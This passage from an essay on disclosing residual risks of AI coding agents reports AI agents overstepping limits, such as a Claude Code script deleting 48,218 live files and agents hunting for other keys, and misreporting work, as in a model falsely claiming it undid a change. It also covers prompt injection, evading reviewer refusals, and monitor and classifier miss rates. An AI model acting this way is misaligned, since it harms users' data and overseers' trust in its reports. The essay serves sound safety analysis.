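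*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted what it found in the live project.

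According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote the script in Python with a safeguard meant to keep it from following symbolic links. The safeguard did not stop the script from following a junction, which also links folders but is technically different. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

The deletion also reached the folder where Git, the version-control system, keeps a project's history. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 files, but their stored contents were gone, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local Git repository is not an independent backup. Commenters on Reddit told the developer to push to a remote repository constantly, which would have helped, but Git restores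 only the files it tracks. If the index was complete, a remote copy would have restored about 7,000 files. Some of the other lost files were Git's own data, but a full backup would still have been safer.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The developer took all of the remaining 48,218 to be live files. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the Reddit post as deleted. The press reports all retell that one post, so their agreement adds little evidence. The mechanism would be easy to test by putting a junction to some disposable files in a test folder, asking the agent to clear the folder and seeing what survives.

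The case also shows how the taxonomies can disagree without either being wrong. In Al Hasan and Biswas's scheme it would count as both a destructive operation and a violation of the user's constraint. Among Anthropic's causes it looks most like an honest mistake, since the agent seems to have misjudged where its script would reach. An entry that described the action would survive either label. If Anthropic wrote one, it might look like this:

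| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Claude Code on Windows; model, version and permission mode not established |
| Failure mode | While clearing an old test copy, the agent's script deletes live project files outside it |
| Trigger | Only if the test copy contains links to live files and the deletion follows them. Reported cause: the agent wrote its own script, whose check for symbolic links missed junctions. Not reproduced |
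| Measured frequency | Not measured; one user's account |
| Severity | By the user's count, 48,218 files and the local Git history; permanent for anything without a separate backup |
| Safeguard | Keep a backup the agent can't reach. Look for junctions before any clean-up, and check how the deletion script treats them |
| Accepted remainder | No decision recorded |
| Evidence | User's post of September 2026, since deleted, and press reports based on it |

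The lack of a backup appears under severity because it did not cause the deletion. It determined how much the developer could recover.

The safeguard row leaves out Claude Code's built-in sandbox because, according to Anthropic, it runs on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows) but not on Windows itself. Even on a supported system, the sandbox might not have helped. If it let the agent write anywhere in the project, it would also let a script delete anything there, and the live files may have been in the project. A Python script would probably not have triggered the prompt for critical folders either, since that prompt covers only rm and rmdir.

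If Anthropic reproduced the failure, it could replace "reported cause" with a confirmed cause and add a failure rate. It should then test other kinds of links and other operating systems, since the underlying error of a clean-up following a link out of its folder is not specific to Windows.

### Three vague warnings, rewritten

Here are three warnings of a common kind, rewritten for an invented coding agent that can use a shared code server and the web. They are based on incidents from Anthropic's log and from Al Hasan and Biswas.

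The first warning is "The agent may take actions you did not intend." It could become:

> If you ask the agent to "clean up old branches", it may delete branches on the shared server as well as on your machine. Your colleagues could lose any work that exists only there. This can happen only if the agent's login has permission to delete branches on the server. We suspect it happens more often when the request does not say which branches to delete, but we have not measured how often it happens.

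To test this, the maker can set up a server with disposable branches and give the agent the vague request many times, then a request that names the local branches. A branch that disappears from the server counts as a failure. Comparing the results would also show whether the vague wording triggers the failure, as suspected. In the meantime, users can name the branches or take away the permission.

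The second is "The agent may access sensitive information." This is true of almost any agent that can open files, so it gives no one a reason to be careful at one moment more than another. A more useful version would be:

> When a command fails with an authorisation error, the agent may search your machine for another key and use it. The key may then appear in an outside service's logs, and you would have to replace it. This can happen only if the agent can read a key that the task does not need. We have not measured how often this happens.

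The maker can plant a decoy key that grants no access and raises an alert if anything tries to use it. The test should count searches for the key separately from attempts to use it, because a search that finds nothing in the test could find a real key on another machine.

The last is "Output may contain errors. Please review important work." One of the incidents in the study shows what such a review might involve. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any that existed, and it changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, it claimed to have reversed the change and reported that a comparison of the files showed no differences. The change was still there. A better warning would be:

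> If you ask the agent to undo a change, it may report that it has done so when the change is still in the file. It may also misreport the result of a comparison. We recommend running the comparison yourself before you rely on the file. We know of this from a user's report and have not measured how often it happens.

This entry lists no trigger beyond the request itself because the report doesn't establish one, and a guess about long sessions or difficult tasks would hide that gap. The test is simple because a program can compare the agent's claim with the actual file.

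All three are longer than the originals. A maker who wrote up every failure this way would soon have a long document.

### How much to list and how much to reveal

Few users will read a list of fifty entries, however good each one is. The evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, which it linked to people paying less attention as the prompts kept coming. It later reported a figure of 97%. A page that someone consults once differs from a prompt that interrupts them every few minutes, but users probably won't have much more patience for it.

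Ranking the list by severity and reversibility lets a user who reads only the first few entries see the failures that could do the most harm. Al Hasan and Biswas's five-point scale is a reasonable starting point. Its top level is for immediate, irreversible harm, such as deleting 3,000 lines of working code. The second is for severe failures that people can repair with a lot of manual work. The third is for damage that is easy to miss, such as switching off security logic so that a failing test passes. The fourth is for code that is merely hard to maintain, and the fifth is for trivial style issues.

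Two adjustments would make the scale work better for disclosures. Reversibility depends on the reader, since the developer with no remote copy lost far more than someone with a nightly backup would have. The maker should rank failures for the person without a backup and mention that a backup makes the loss easier to reverse. False reports of success should also rank higher. An agent's false claim to have reversed a change stops the user from noticing a more serious failure while they can still repair it, even though the claim may seem minor on its own. For this reason, failure mode and effects analysis scores how hard a failure is to detect as well as how bad it is.

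The complete list still has to exist somewhere, because a company approving the tool may care about an entry that most users would skip. For example, an agent once set up an oversized cloud database for a 35-megabyte dataset, costing its user $2,400 over six months. A finance department needs to know about that failure, even if a hobbyist working on one laptop can ignore it.

Another objection is that a precise description of a weakness helps attackers exploit it. This is a greater concern for prompt injections and ways around a safeguard, where the trigger may amount to instructions for an attack. It is a small concern for much of the list. For example, no attacker benefits from reading that "cancel my job" is ambiguous.

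In those cases the maker can state the effect and withhold the method. An entry might say that text hidden in a web page can make the agent send project files to an outside address, that this requires live web access, and that turning web access off prevents it. Users need this information to protect themselves, but they don't need the hidden text itself, which an attacker would still have to work out. If the method is already public, as with DNS rebinding, omitting it achieves little, and a full description lets engineers check their own defences.

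Anthropic has published a good deal about how auto mode's classifier works, including that it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of files or web pages the agent has read. An attacker could learn something from that, but the design keeps text planted in a page from reaching the classifier directly, even if the attacker knows how the classifier works.

If a maker withholds its test method, outsiders can't rerun the test, and the maker could be citing "security reasons" to protect a weak claim rather than its users. The entry should therefore state that the maker has withheld the method, give the reason, and name a date or an event, such as the release of a fix, after which the maker will publish it. In the meantime, the maker can give the method to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement.

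## Reporting test results so that a reader can use them

Most of the sample entries give the frequency of a failure as "not measured". A test can replace those words with a number, but the number means little unless the entry describes the test. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the model GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 for resisting prompt injections planted in the outside services it connects to. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in an estimated 27% of scenarios. These results are compatible because the July test used known attacks, while Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its own contests and counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of 15 attempts worked.

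To use a rate, a reader needs to know what event the tester counted, how many trials there were, where the cases came from, which settings applied, which safeguards were on, who or what scored the results, and how uncertain the figure is.

### What Anthropic measured in auto mode

Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode provides most of these details. Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

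- 10,000 tool calls from employees' real use of Claude Code, to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless actions;
- the 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions, to measure how often it lets real dangerous actions through;
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as sending sensitive files to an outside address.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and can overrule the filter.

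| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages, as deployed | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A disclosure should give the miss rate and the rate of false blocks together, because a classifier that blocked everything would miss nothing. Anthropic tried a version that was given only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The two rates also have to describe the same system. For example, a disclosure shouldn't pair the filter's 6.6% miss rate with the full system's 0.4% rate of false blocks, because no single system had both.

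With all seven details, the 17% figure looks like this:

| Detail | The 17% figure |
|---|---|
| Event counted | The classifier approves an overeager action |
| Trials | 52 actions |
| Source of cases | Employees' sessions in which someone refused the action or flagged it afterwards |
| Settings | Both stages, running on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Safeguards | The classifier itself; no human approval |
| Scorer | Human refusals and later flags; labelling rules not published |
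| Uncertainty | Not published; about 9% to 30% by the calculation below |

The figure may not apply to all overeager actions, because the test set contains only those that somebody noticed. Users approve nearly every prompt, so others probably went unnoticed. If those were subtler, the classifier may miss a larger share of them.

Anthropic also used the 52 actions while designing the classifier, to tune the fast filter and to decide which parts of a session the classifier should see. Systems tend to score better on the cases that guided their design than on new ones, so testing on a new set of actions would give a fairer result.

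Auto mode allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 tool calls include these actions. If half of them did skip the classifier, the 40 or so false blocks would be 0.8% of the actions it reviewed. Harmful edits inside the project also skip the classifier. Anthropic allows this because users can review those edits through version control, but a maker should still tell readers that the classifier's miss rate doesn't cover them.

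### How much 52 cases can show

With only 52 cases, chance has a large effect on the result. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. The Wilson interval suits small samples and rates near zero, where the simpler "plus or minus" formula can give a lower limit below zero. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

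> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 9 misses in 52, p is 0.173 and the formula gives 0.196 ± 0.102, so the classifier might miss about 9% to 30% of overeager actions. The larger sets give narrower intervals, about 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic leaks and 0.3% to 0.5% for the false blocks.

The count of nine is an inference from the published percentage. Nine misses in 52 would be 17.3%, which fits. But the fast filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs over the same actions. Averaging smooths out the classifier's inconsistency but adds no new actions, so the interval should still be based on 52. If Anthropic had published the counts and the number of runs, readers wouldn't have to guess.

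The interval also accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled. It is valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the ones the reader will face. A reader would learn less from ten actions in one employee's session than from ten in different sessions, and no formula can correct for the subtle actions that nobody flagged.

### From a miss rate to expected harm

A miss rate is the share of dangerous attempts that get through, but a company also needs to know how many attempts there will be. Suppose its agents make 50,000 tool calls a month and one call in 1,000 is an overeager attempt, for a total of 50 attempts a month. At a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would let through about 8.5 of them, or between about 5 and 15 based on the interval above. It would also block about 200 harmless actions.

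The expected number of misses depends heavily on the assumed rate of attempts. At one attempt per 10,000 calls, the company would expect less than one miss a month, and at one per 100 it would expect 85. The company can't get this rate from Anthropic's test, because the test began with actions that people had already identified as overeager.

A company could use its own logs to estimate how many overeager actions its AI system attempts and how many the classifier misses. If the classifier correctly blocked 40 overeager actions in a month, and it catches 83% of them, there were probably about 48 attempts and 8 misses. Someone would first have to separate the correct blocks from the false ones, because the log might also contain 200 false blocks.

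A miss may cause little or no loss, because the command may fail or a backup may make the damage easy to repair. The expected number of misses therefore belongs in the frequency row, next to a separate account of severity. Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would do without auto mode.

When a single failure would be as serious as deleting the only copy of a database, the chance of at least one failure is more useful to readers than the expected number. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one of ten overeager attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83^10, or 84%. At the limits of the interval for the miss rate, that chance is 63% and 97%.

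The formula assumes that every use carries the same independent risk, which may not hold in long sessions. In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in dots, a product whose agents work through one task after another. Moderate violations of the agent's authority appeared in 8.6% of sequences of seven tasks and 19.7% of sequences of twelve. With a constant risk per task, the formula predicts about 14% for the longer sequences. OpenAI doesn't report how many sequences it ran, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the agent loses track of its limits as it completes more tasks, in which case a rate from short sessions would understate the risk in long ones.

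### What a perfect score can rule out

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. So after 100 clean trials, a reader can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000, below about 0.3%.

OpenAI gives the denominators for several of its tests of dots. In one test, misleading hints encouraged the agents to take unauthorised actions, and they took none in 151 tasks. The true rate could still be as high as 2%.

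In another test, an attacking model made 2,638 attempts to trick the agents by email and never succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would give an upper limit of about 0.11% on the success rate. But the attempts came in 100 chains, and within each chain the attacker kept revising one email in response to the agents' behaviour, so attempts in the same chain are related. A cautious reader would count the chains instead, which gives a limit of 3%. Both limits apply only to attackers of this kind, since a stronger one might succeed.

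The score of 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol has no trial count. The same score could come from 20 trials or 20,000, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 15% or 0.015%. A determined reader can narrow this down because the smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.999 on the same test. If each case was a simple pass or fail, Luna failed at least one, and one failure rounds to 0.999 only if there were at least 667 cases. With no failures in 667 cases, Sol's failure rate would probably be below about 0.45%. But 1.000 is a rounded figure, so Sol could have failed one case if there were more than 2,000.

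Readers shouldn't have to work this out from another model's score, when "0 of 667" takes hardly more space than "1.000". The table also gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1.000, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave it 0.963 in April for prompt injection in connectors. OpenAI warns that comparison scores come from recent snapshots of older models and may vary slightly. But here the failure rate fell from nearly 4% to almost nothing, and the two tables don't show whether the model, the attacks or the scoring had changed.

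By September, OpenAI had retired the test because recent models did too well on it for it to be informative any longer. A perfect score may therefore mean that the test has become too easy, so a maker who reports one should also report the hardest test that the model still fails.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

In large tests, another model usually decides which runs count as failures. It can miss real failures and flag harmless runs. If the maker has measured both kinds of error, a reader can correct the observed rate:

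> true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Recall is the share of real failures that the scorer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose a scorer flags 5% of runs and has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. The corrected failure rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 3.4%, and nearly two-fifths of the flags are false alarms.

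OpenAI measured the recall of a monitor that grades coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Staff had labelled 21 real transcripts as severity 3, which covers serious actions such as disabling a monitoring system. The monitor graded each transcript ten times and flagged it at that level 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. As with the 52 overeager actions, repeated grading adds no new cases, so the 97.6% is based on 21 examples.

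In the same card, OpenAI reports severity-3 behaviour in 0.01% of GPT-5.5's simulated coding work. Correcting for the monitor's 97.6% recall hardly changes this figure, but false alarms could change it much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 20,000, about half of the observed 0.01% would be false. The rarer the failure, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for the count to be reliable.

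A scorer may also do badly on failures that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI checked this by removing the description of a known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and grading the transcripts again. The monitor still graded 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but it graded fewer than half of them at 3. A disclosure that counted only severity 3 could therefore miss more than half of the serious cases of a new kind of failure.

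In two of the tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's reviewers examined a flagged run and judged it a false alarm. Checking flagged runs is sensible, but if reviewers check only those, their corrections can only lower the failure rate. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

### Settings, safeguards and versions of a test

A model's failure rate can change a lot depending on whether a safeguard is on. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol through difficult tasks in simulated workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files made mistakes easy. Without instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation, the model caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases. With those instructions, which users get by default, it did so in 8.0%. For unauthorised transactions, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The lower figures are more useful to people who use the product as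 shipped, and the higher ones to developers who plan to build on the model without those instructions.

A disclosure should also state the reasoning setting used in each test. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that reflects the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest setting, to find the model's upper limit. Testing safety at the lowest setting makes sense for a chatbot, but the maker of a coding agent should report safety results at the highest settings too, because OpenAI suspected that the model's tendency to overstep in coding work came partly from its persistence at those settings.

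A test may change even when its name stays the same. OpenAI built a test of whether an agent would try to get around a refusal by the automatic reviewer in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs on the original version and in 7.3% on a slightly updated version later that month. A reader who compared a new model's score on the updated test with Sol's score on the original would underestimate any improvement.

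### One test across four system cards

OpenAI's test of accidental data destruction shows how these problems add up over time. The test, which first appears in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), measures how well the model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. During training, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits partway through a task and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

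Testing a model on the behaviour it was trained for is a fair way to check that the training worked. The result is weaker evidence of whether the model will lose data in other ways, such as through a clean-up script that follows a link into a live project.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, the training is the same, but OpenAI had also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex. These told the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on. The cards from April and July give the following scores, where 1 is best:

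| Card | Model | Avoided destruction | Avoided it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Not given |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Not given |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Not given |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | Not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
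| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The scores can't establish that the models improved until April and then got worse, because the instructions changed too. OpenAI says in the July card that it tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwriting, and that it trained the GPT-5.6 models to manage without it. Part of the rise from 0.76 to 0.88 may therefore have come from the extra prompting, and part of the later fall from removing it. The card doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 kept the extra prompting when OpenAI tested it again for the July table.

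Running both models with and without the extra instructions would separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions. Users choosing between the products as shipped have less need for this separation, since the older product included the instructions. It matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the model itself had become more careless, or whether restoring the instructions would help.

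OpenAI describes Sol's score of 0.83 as slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. But the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. Without the number of trials, a reader can't tell whether the difference is real. With 100 trials per model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from Sol failing about 5 percentage points less often than GPT-5.5 to about 15 points more often. With 1,000 trials per model, it would run from about 2 to 8 points more often.

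The combined score in the last column is useful because a model could get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing. But it can hide a change in risk. Sol and GPT-5.5 both completed 44% of the tasks without overwriting anything, but Sol overwrote the user's work more often in the rest. A disclosure should give both scores, as OpenAI did.

A second test in the April card gave much lower scores. The agent had to undo its own changes at the end of a long task while leaving the simulated user's work alone. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 0.57 of cases. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in only 0.08, although it had scored 0.88 on the main test. A reader who saw only the 0.88 would have had little warning that the model rarely preserved the user's work when undoing its own changes.

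The September card for GPT-6 Astra reports destructive actions from a workplace test. Without the confirmation instructions, OpenAI found them in 2.9% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for Astra. With the instructions, the rate was 0.0% for both models. These figures can't extend the earlier series because the workplace test covers tasks in a browser and in office software, and it counts failures instead of successes. Sol's rates of 17% and 2.9% come from different situations, so putting them in one graph would misleadingly suggest a dramatic improvement. The card doesn't give a trial count for the zeros either.

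### Forecasting rates by replaying past conversations

Hard tests show what a model does in difficult cases, but not how often those cases occur. OpenAI tries to estimate this with a method it calls deployment simulation. For ChatGPT, it samples past conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then labels the new replies, and OpenAI uses the share labeled as violations as its forecast. In the July card, OpenAI estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

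OpenAI checks the method by replaying an old model on its own past conversations and comparing the result with what that model did. For content that breaks OpenAI's policies, the simulated rate was too high or too low by a median factor of 1.2. An error of that size in the harassment estimate would put the real rate between about 7 and 10 in 100,000. For deception and other misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the median factor was 1.5. Since these are medians, half of the categories had larger errors. For policy violations, the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories.

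This check covers less than a real forecast does because it used GPT-5.5 on conversations with GPT-5.5, so it couldn't capture any change in how people behave when they get a new model. OpenAI also couldn't check the forecasts it had made before releasing GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. OpenAI reports that its separate research found forecasts to be imperfect but highly correlated with later outcomes.

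Comparing simulations of the new and old models avoids some of these errors, since flaws in the method should affect both. But OpenAI tested for differences across many categories at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten categories with no real change could look significant by chance.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their commands change files and call outside services. OpenAI gives another model a copy of the project, the original session and a record of earlier tool responses, and has it generate the responses the tools would have given. To measure realism, OpenAI has a judge model pick the real session from a pair. In the July simulation, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This result is encouraging, but unlike the figures of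 1.2x and 1.5x for ChatGPT, it doesn't measure the error in a failure rate.

The method has three other limits when used on agents. The new model takes over only for the final turn, so the simulation can't reveal problems that the model would have created for itself earlier in the session. The sessions come from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns that the results don't directly measure safety for outside users. Finally, the model may realise that the situation is artificial. In the September simulation, OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too low.

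Even so, readers can use the September results because OpenAI published the counts. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's final turns and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above. From these counts, a reader can calculate Wilson intervals of about 0.045% to 0.088% for Astra and 0.107% to 0.169% for Sol. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI wrote in the July card that Sol went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, but that "absolute rates remain low", without giving a number for "low". Whether a rate is low depends on how much work the agent does. At Sol's later rate of 0.135%, one person running ten tasks would have about a 1% chance of a serious flag, while a company running 1,000 tasks a day would have a 74% chance of at least one each day.

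It would be wrong to set this 0.135% against GPT-5.5's 0.01% from April and conclude that the rate had risen thirteenfold. OpenAI had changed the severity levels between the cards, and by September it was tracking 11 categories of misbehaviour instead of 6. With the September figures, though, the claim that rates are low could become:

> We replayed 54,218 of our employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the final turn. An automatic monitor flagged 73 of those turns (0.135%; 95% interval 0.107% to 0.169%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. We have not corrected this figure for the monitor's errors. Rates outside our company may differ.

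## Stating which remaining risks have been accepted

In the "accepted remainder" row of a disclosure, the maker should explain why it released the product despite the failures it had measured. For example, Anthropic shipped auto mode with a classifier that had missed 17% of the overeager actions in its test. That may have been a sensible decision, but readers can judge it only if they know what Anthropic compared the 17% with and which uses it had in mind.

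### Unmeasured, unfixed and accepted risks

A risk can remain in a product because nobody has measured it, because a fix isn't ready, or because the maker has decided to accept it. If nobody has measured the risk, readers should allow for the problem happening often. If a fix is coming, readers may prefer to wait for it, so they need a date or a version number. If the maker has accepted the risk, waiting won't help, and readers have to protect themselves or choose another tool.

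Google was inconsistent about whether it had accepted known risks in Antigravity, a coding environment with a built-in agent that it released on 18 November 2025. Its public "known issues" page soon covered planted instructions that could make the agent leak data or run commands. Willison (2025) describes these as problems that Google was working to fix. But when the security company Mindgard reported a flaw on 19 November, Google pointed to the same page and closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025). Google reopened the report after Mindgard objected, then passed it to the product team to decide whether to fix the flaw. In the meantime, users could not have known whether to wait for a fix.

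A maker that accepts a risk only until a fix arrives should say so and give an end date. If the fix will take three months, the maker has accepted the risk for three months. Without a date, "we are working on it" can describe a risk that stays in the product for years. A maker that releases a product with an unmeasured risk has also accepted that risk, without knowing how large it is. It should say that it hasn't measured the risk and explain why it didn't wait until it had.

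### Design changes and guards come before warnings

Before accepting a risk, the maker should try to reduce it. Safety engineers prefer to change the design so that the danger cannot arise. If they can't do that, they add a guard that blocks or limits the harm. They turn to warnings last, because a warning works only if someone reads it, remembers it and acts on it at the right moment.

GitHub uses all three for its Copilot cloud agent, which works on code in an environment that GitHub runs. By design, the agent can push code to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own work. As guards, GitHub restricts the agent's internet access and scans the agent's code for exposed keys and unsafe dependencies. GitHub also warns users to review and test everything the agent writes before merging it. To back up this warning, it requires a human to review and merge the agent's changes, and it stops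 the person who requested the work from approving it. These rules prevent the agent from skipping the review, although GitHub can't make the reviewer read carefully.

In the sample entry on the 48,218 deleted files, the instruction to look for junctions before a clean-up is only a warning to users. A guard could make the live project read-only while the agent repairs the copy. With a different design, the agent would work on a separate machine with no links to the live files.

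ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* lists the standard's means of controlling risk as design changes, protective measures and safety information, which makers must consider in that order. ISO requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. Under the 2019 edition, makers must disclose residual risks after they have evaluated the overall risk and judged it acceptable, so they can't use disclosure to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, an article from BSI, the British standards body, explains that if the overall risk is unacceptable, the maker must add controls, change the device or restrict its intended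 use. If none of these is enough, the maker has to abandon the device.

BSI also explains that makers must consider their risks together as well as one by one, because several small risks can combine into a large one. For example, it may be acceptable for an agent either to read stored keys or to reach the open web, but an agent that can do both could send the keys to a stranger.

The standard distinguishes disclosing a residual risk from giving safety information. A disclosure describes what can still go wrong, so that people can decide whether to use the device. Safety information explains how to prevent harm. "The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions" is a disclosure, while "review changes to production systems yourself" is safety information. Users need both, because the instruction alone doesn't show how much risk remains if they follow it.

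Makers must also decide which residual risks to disclose. Under ISO 14971, they disclose the significant ones. European medical-device rules require them to inform users of any residual risks, according to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. For a coding agent, the narrower rule would suit the main list of risks, and the broader rule would suit a complete list for companies that want one.

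The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, advises organisations to document the risks that remain after treatment, both for companies that acquire an AI system and for the people who use it. NIST expects this to make providers think through the risks of release and to inform users about possible harm. Like ISO, it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

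The Johner Institute points out that the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 explicitly requires makers to analyse "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they didn't intend but could have predicted. For a coding agent, this would include approving commands without reading them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had created a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. A maker with these figures can't reasonably accept a risk by assuming that users check every command.

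### The parts of an acceptance statement

Once the maker has done what it reasonably can about a risk, it can write down what it has accepted. A complete statement gives:

- what still gets through, how often, and how bad it could be;
- which further safeguard the maker rejected, and why;
- who made the decision, and when;
- who bears the loss if the failure happens;
- which uses the acceptance does not cover;
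- what would make the maker reconsider.

The rejected safeguard shows what the maker would have had to give up to reduce the risk further. For example, Anthropic hides the results of the agent's tools from the auto mode classifier to keep planted text away from it. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. It also found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could see the agent's messages and the tool results. Readers can see the reasons for this choice even if they disagree with it.

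Anthropic could also have used the classifier's fast filter alone, which missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the earlier example of a company whose agents make 50,000 tool calls a month, 50 of them overeager, the filter alone would let through about 3 overeager calls instead of 8 or 9, but it would block about 4,250 harmless ones instead of 200. That is roughly 780 extra false blocks for each additional overeager call stopped. A false block usually leads to one retry, but at this rate false blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 per session after about 235 calls, and Claude Code would have to stop and ask the user. Anthropic's choice seems right for most programming, though someone working near a live customer database might prefer the stricter filter.

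The statement should name a person or role with the authority to stop the release, so that customers know where to send new evidence. It should also describe possible losses frankly, because the person who accepts a risk is often not the one who would suffer from it. For example, an agent might delete a branch belonging to the user's colleague, who may never have agreed to use the agent.

Here is a full statement for an invented coding agent that can use a company's code server and test databases. The figures are invented too.

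> In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those you have not authorised. In our October 2026 test, it let through 18 of 120 unauthorised actions (15%; 95% interval 10% to 22%). The worst would have deleted a shared test database that had no backup. Asking you to confirm every deletion outside the project folder would have stopped 11 of the 18, but we did not make this the default because testers saw a prompt about every 20 minutes and, by the second week, approved nearly all of them within a second. You can turn it on under "Confirm deletions". Our head of product security, who can stop a release, accepted the remaining risk on 16 November 2026. If a harmful action gets through, you, your employer or colleagues who share your systems will bear the loss, and we can't restore deleted data. We have not accepted this risk for live databases, for data without a tested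 backup, or for tasks that run while nobody is watching. Auto mode will not start if the agent has a key to a system that your administrator has marked as live. We will review this decision by 16 February 2027, or sooner if a new test finds a miss rate above 20%, if a user permanently loses data because of an approved action, or if we change the reviewing model or its rules.

The maker's lawyers would probably want to cut the paragraph about losses, but a company needs it to decide what to back up or insure. The paragraph describes what would happen in practice and doesn't settle who is legally liable. The restriction on live databases is stronger than a warning because the harness enforces it, but it depends on the administrator marking those systems correctly.

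### Anthropic's case for auto mode

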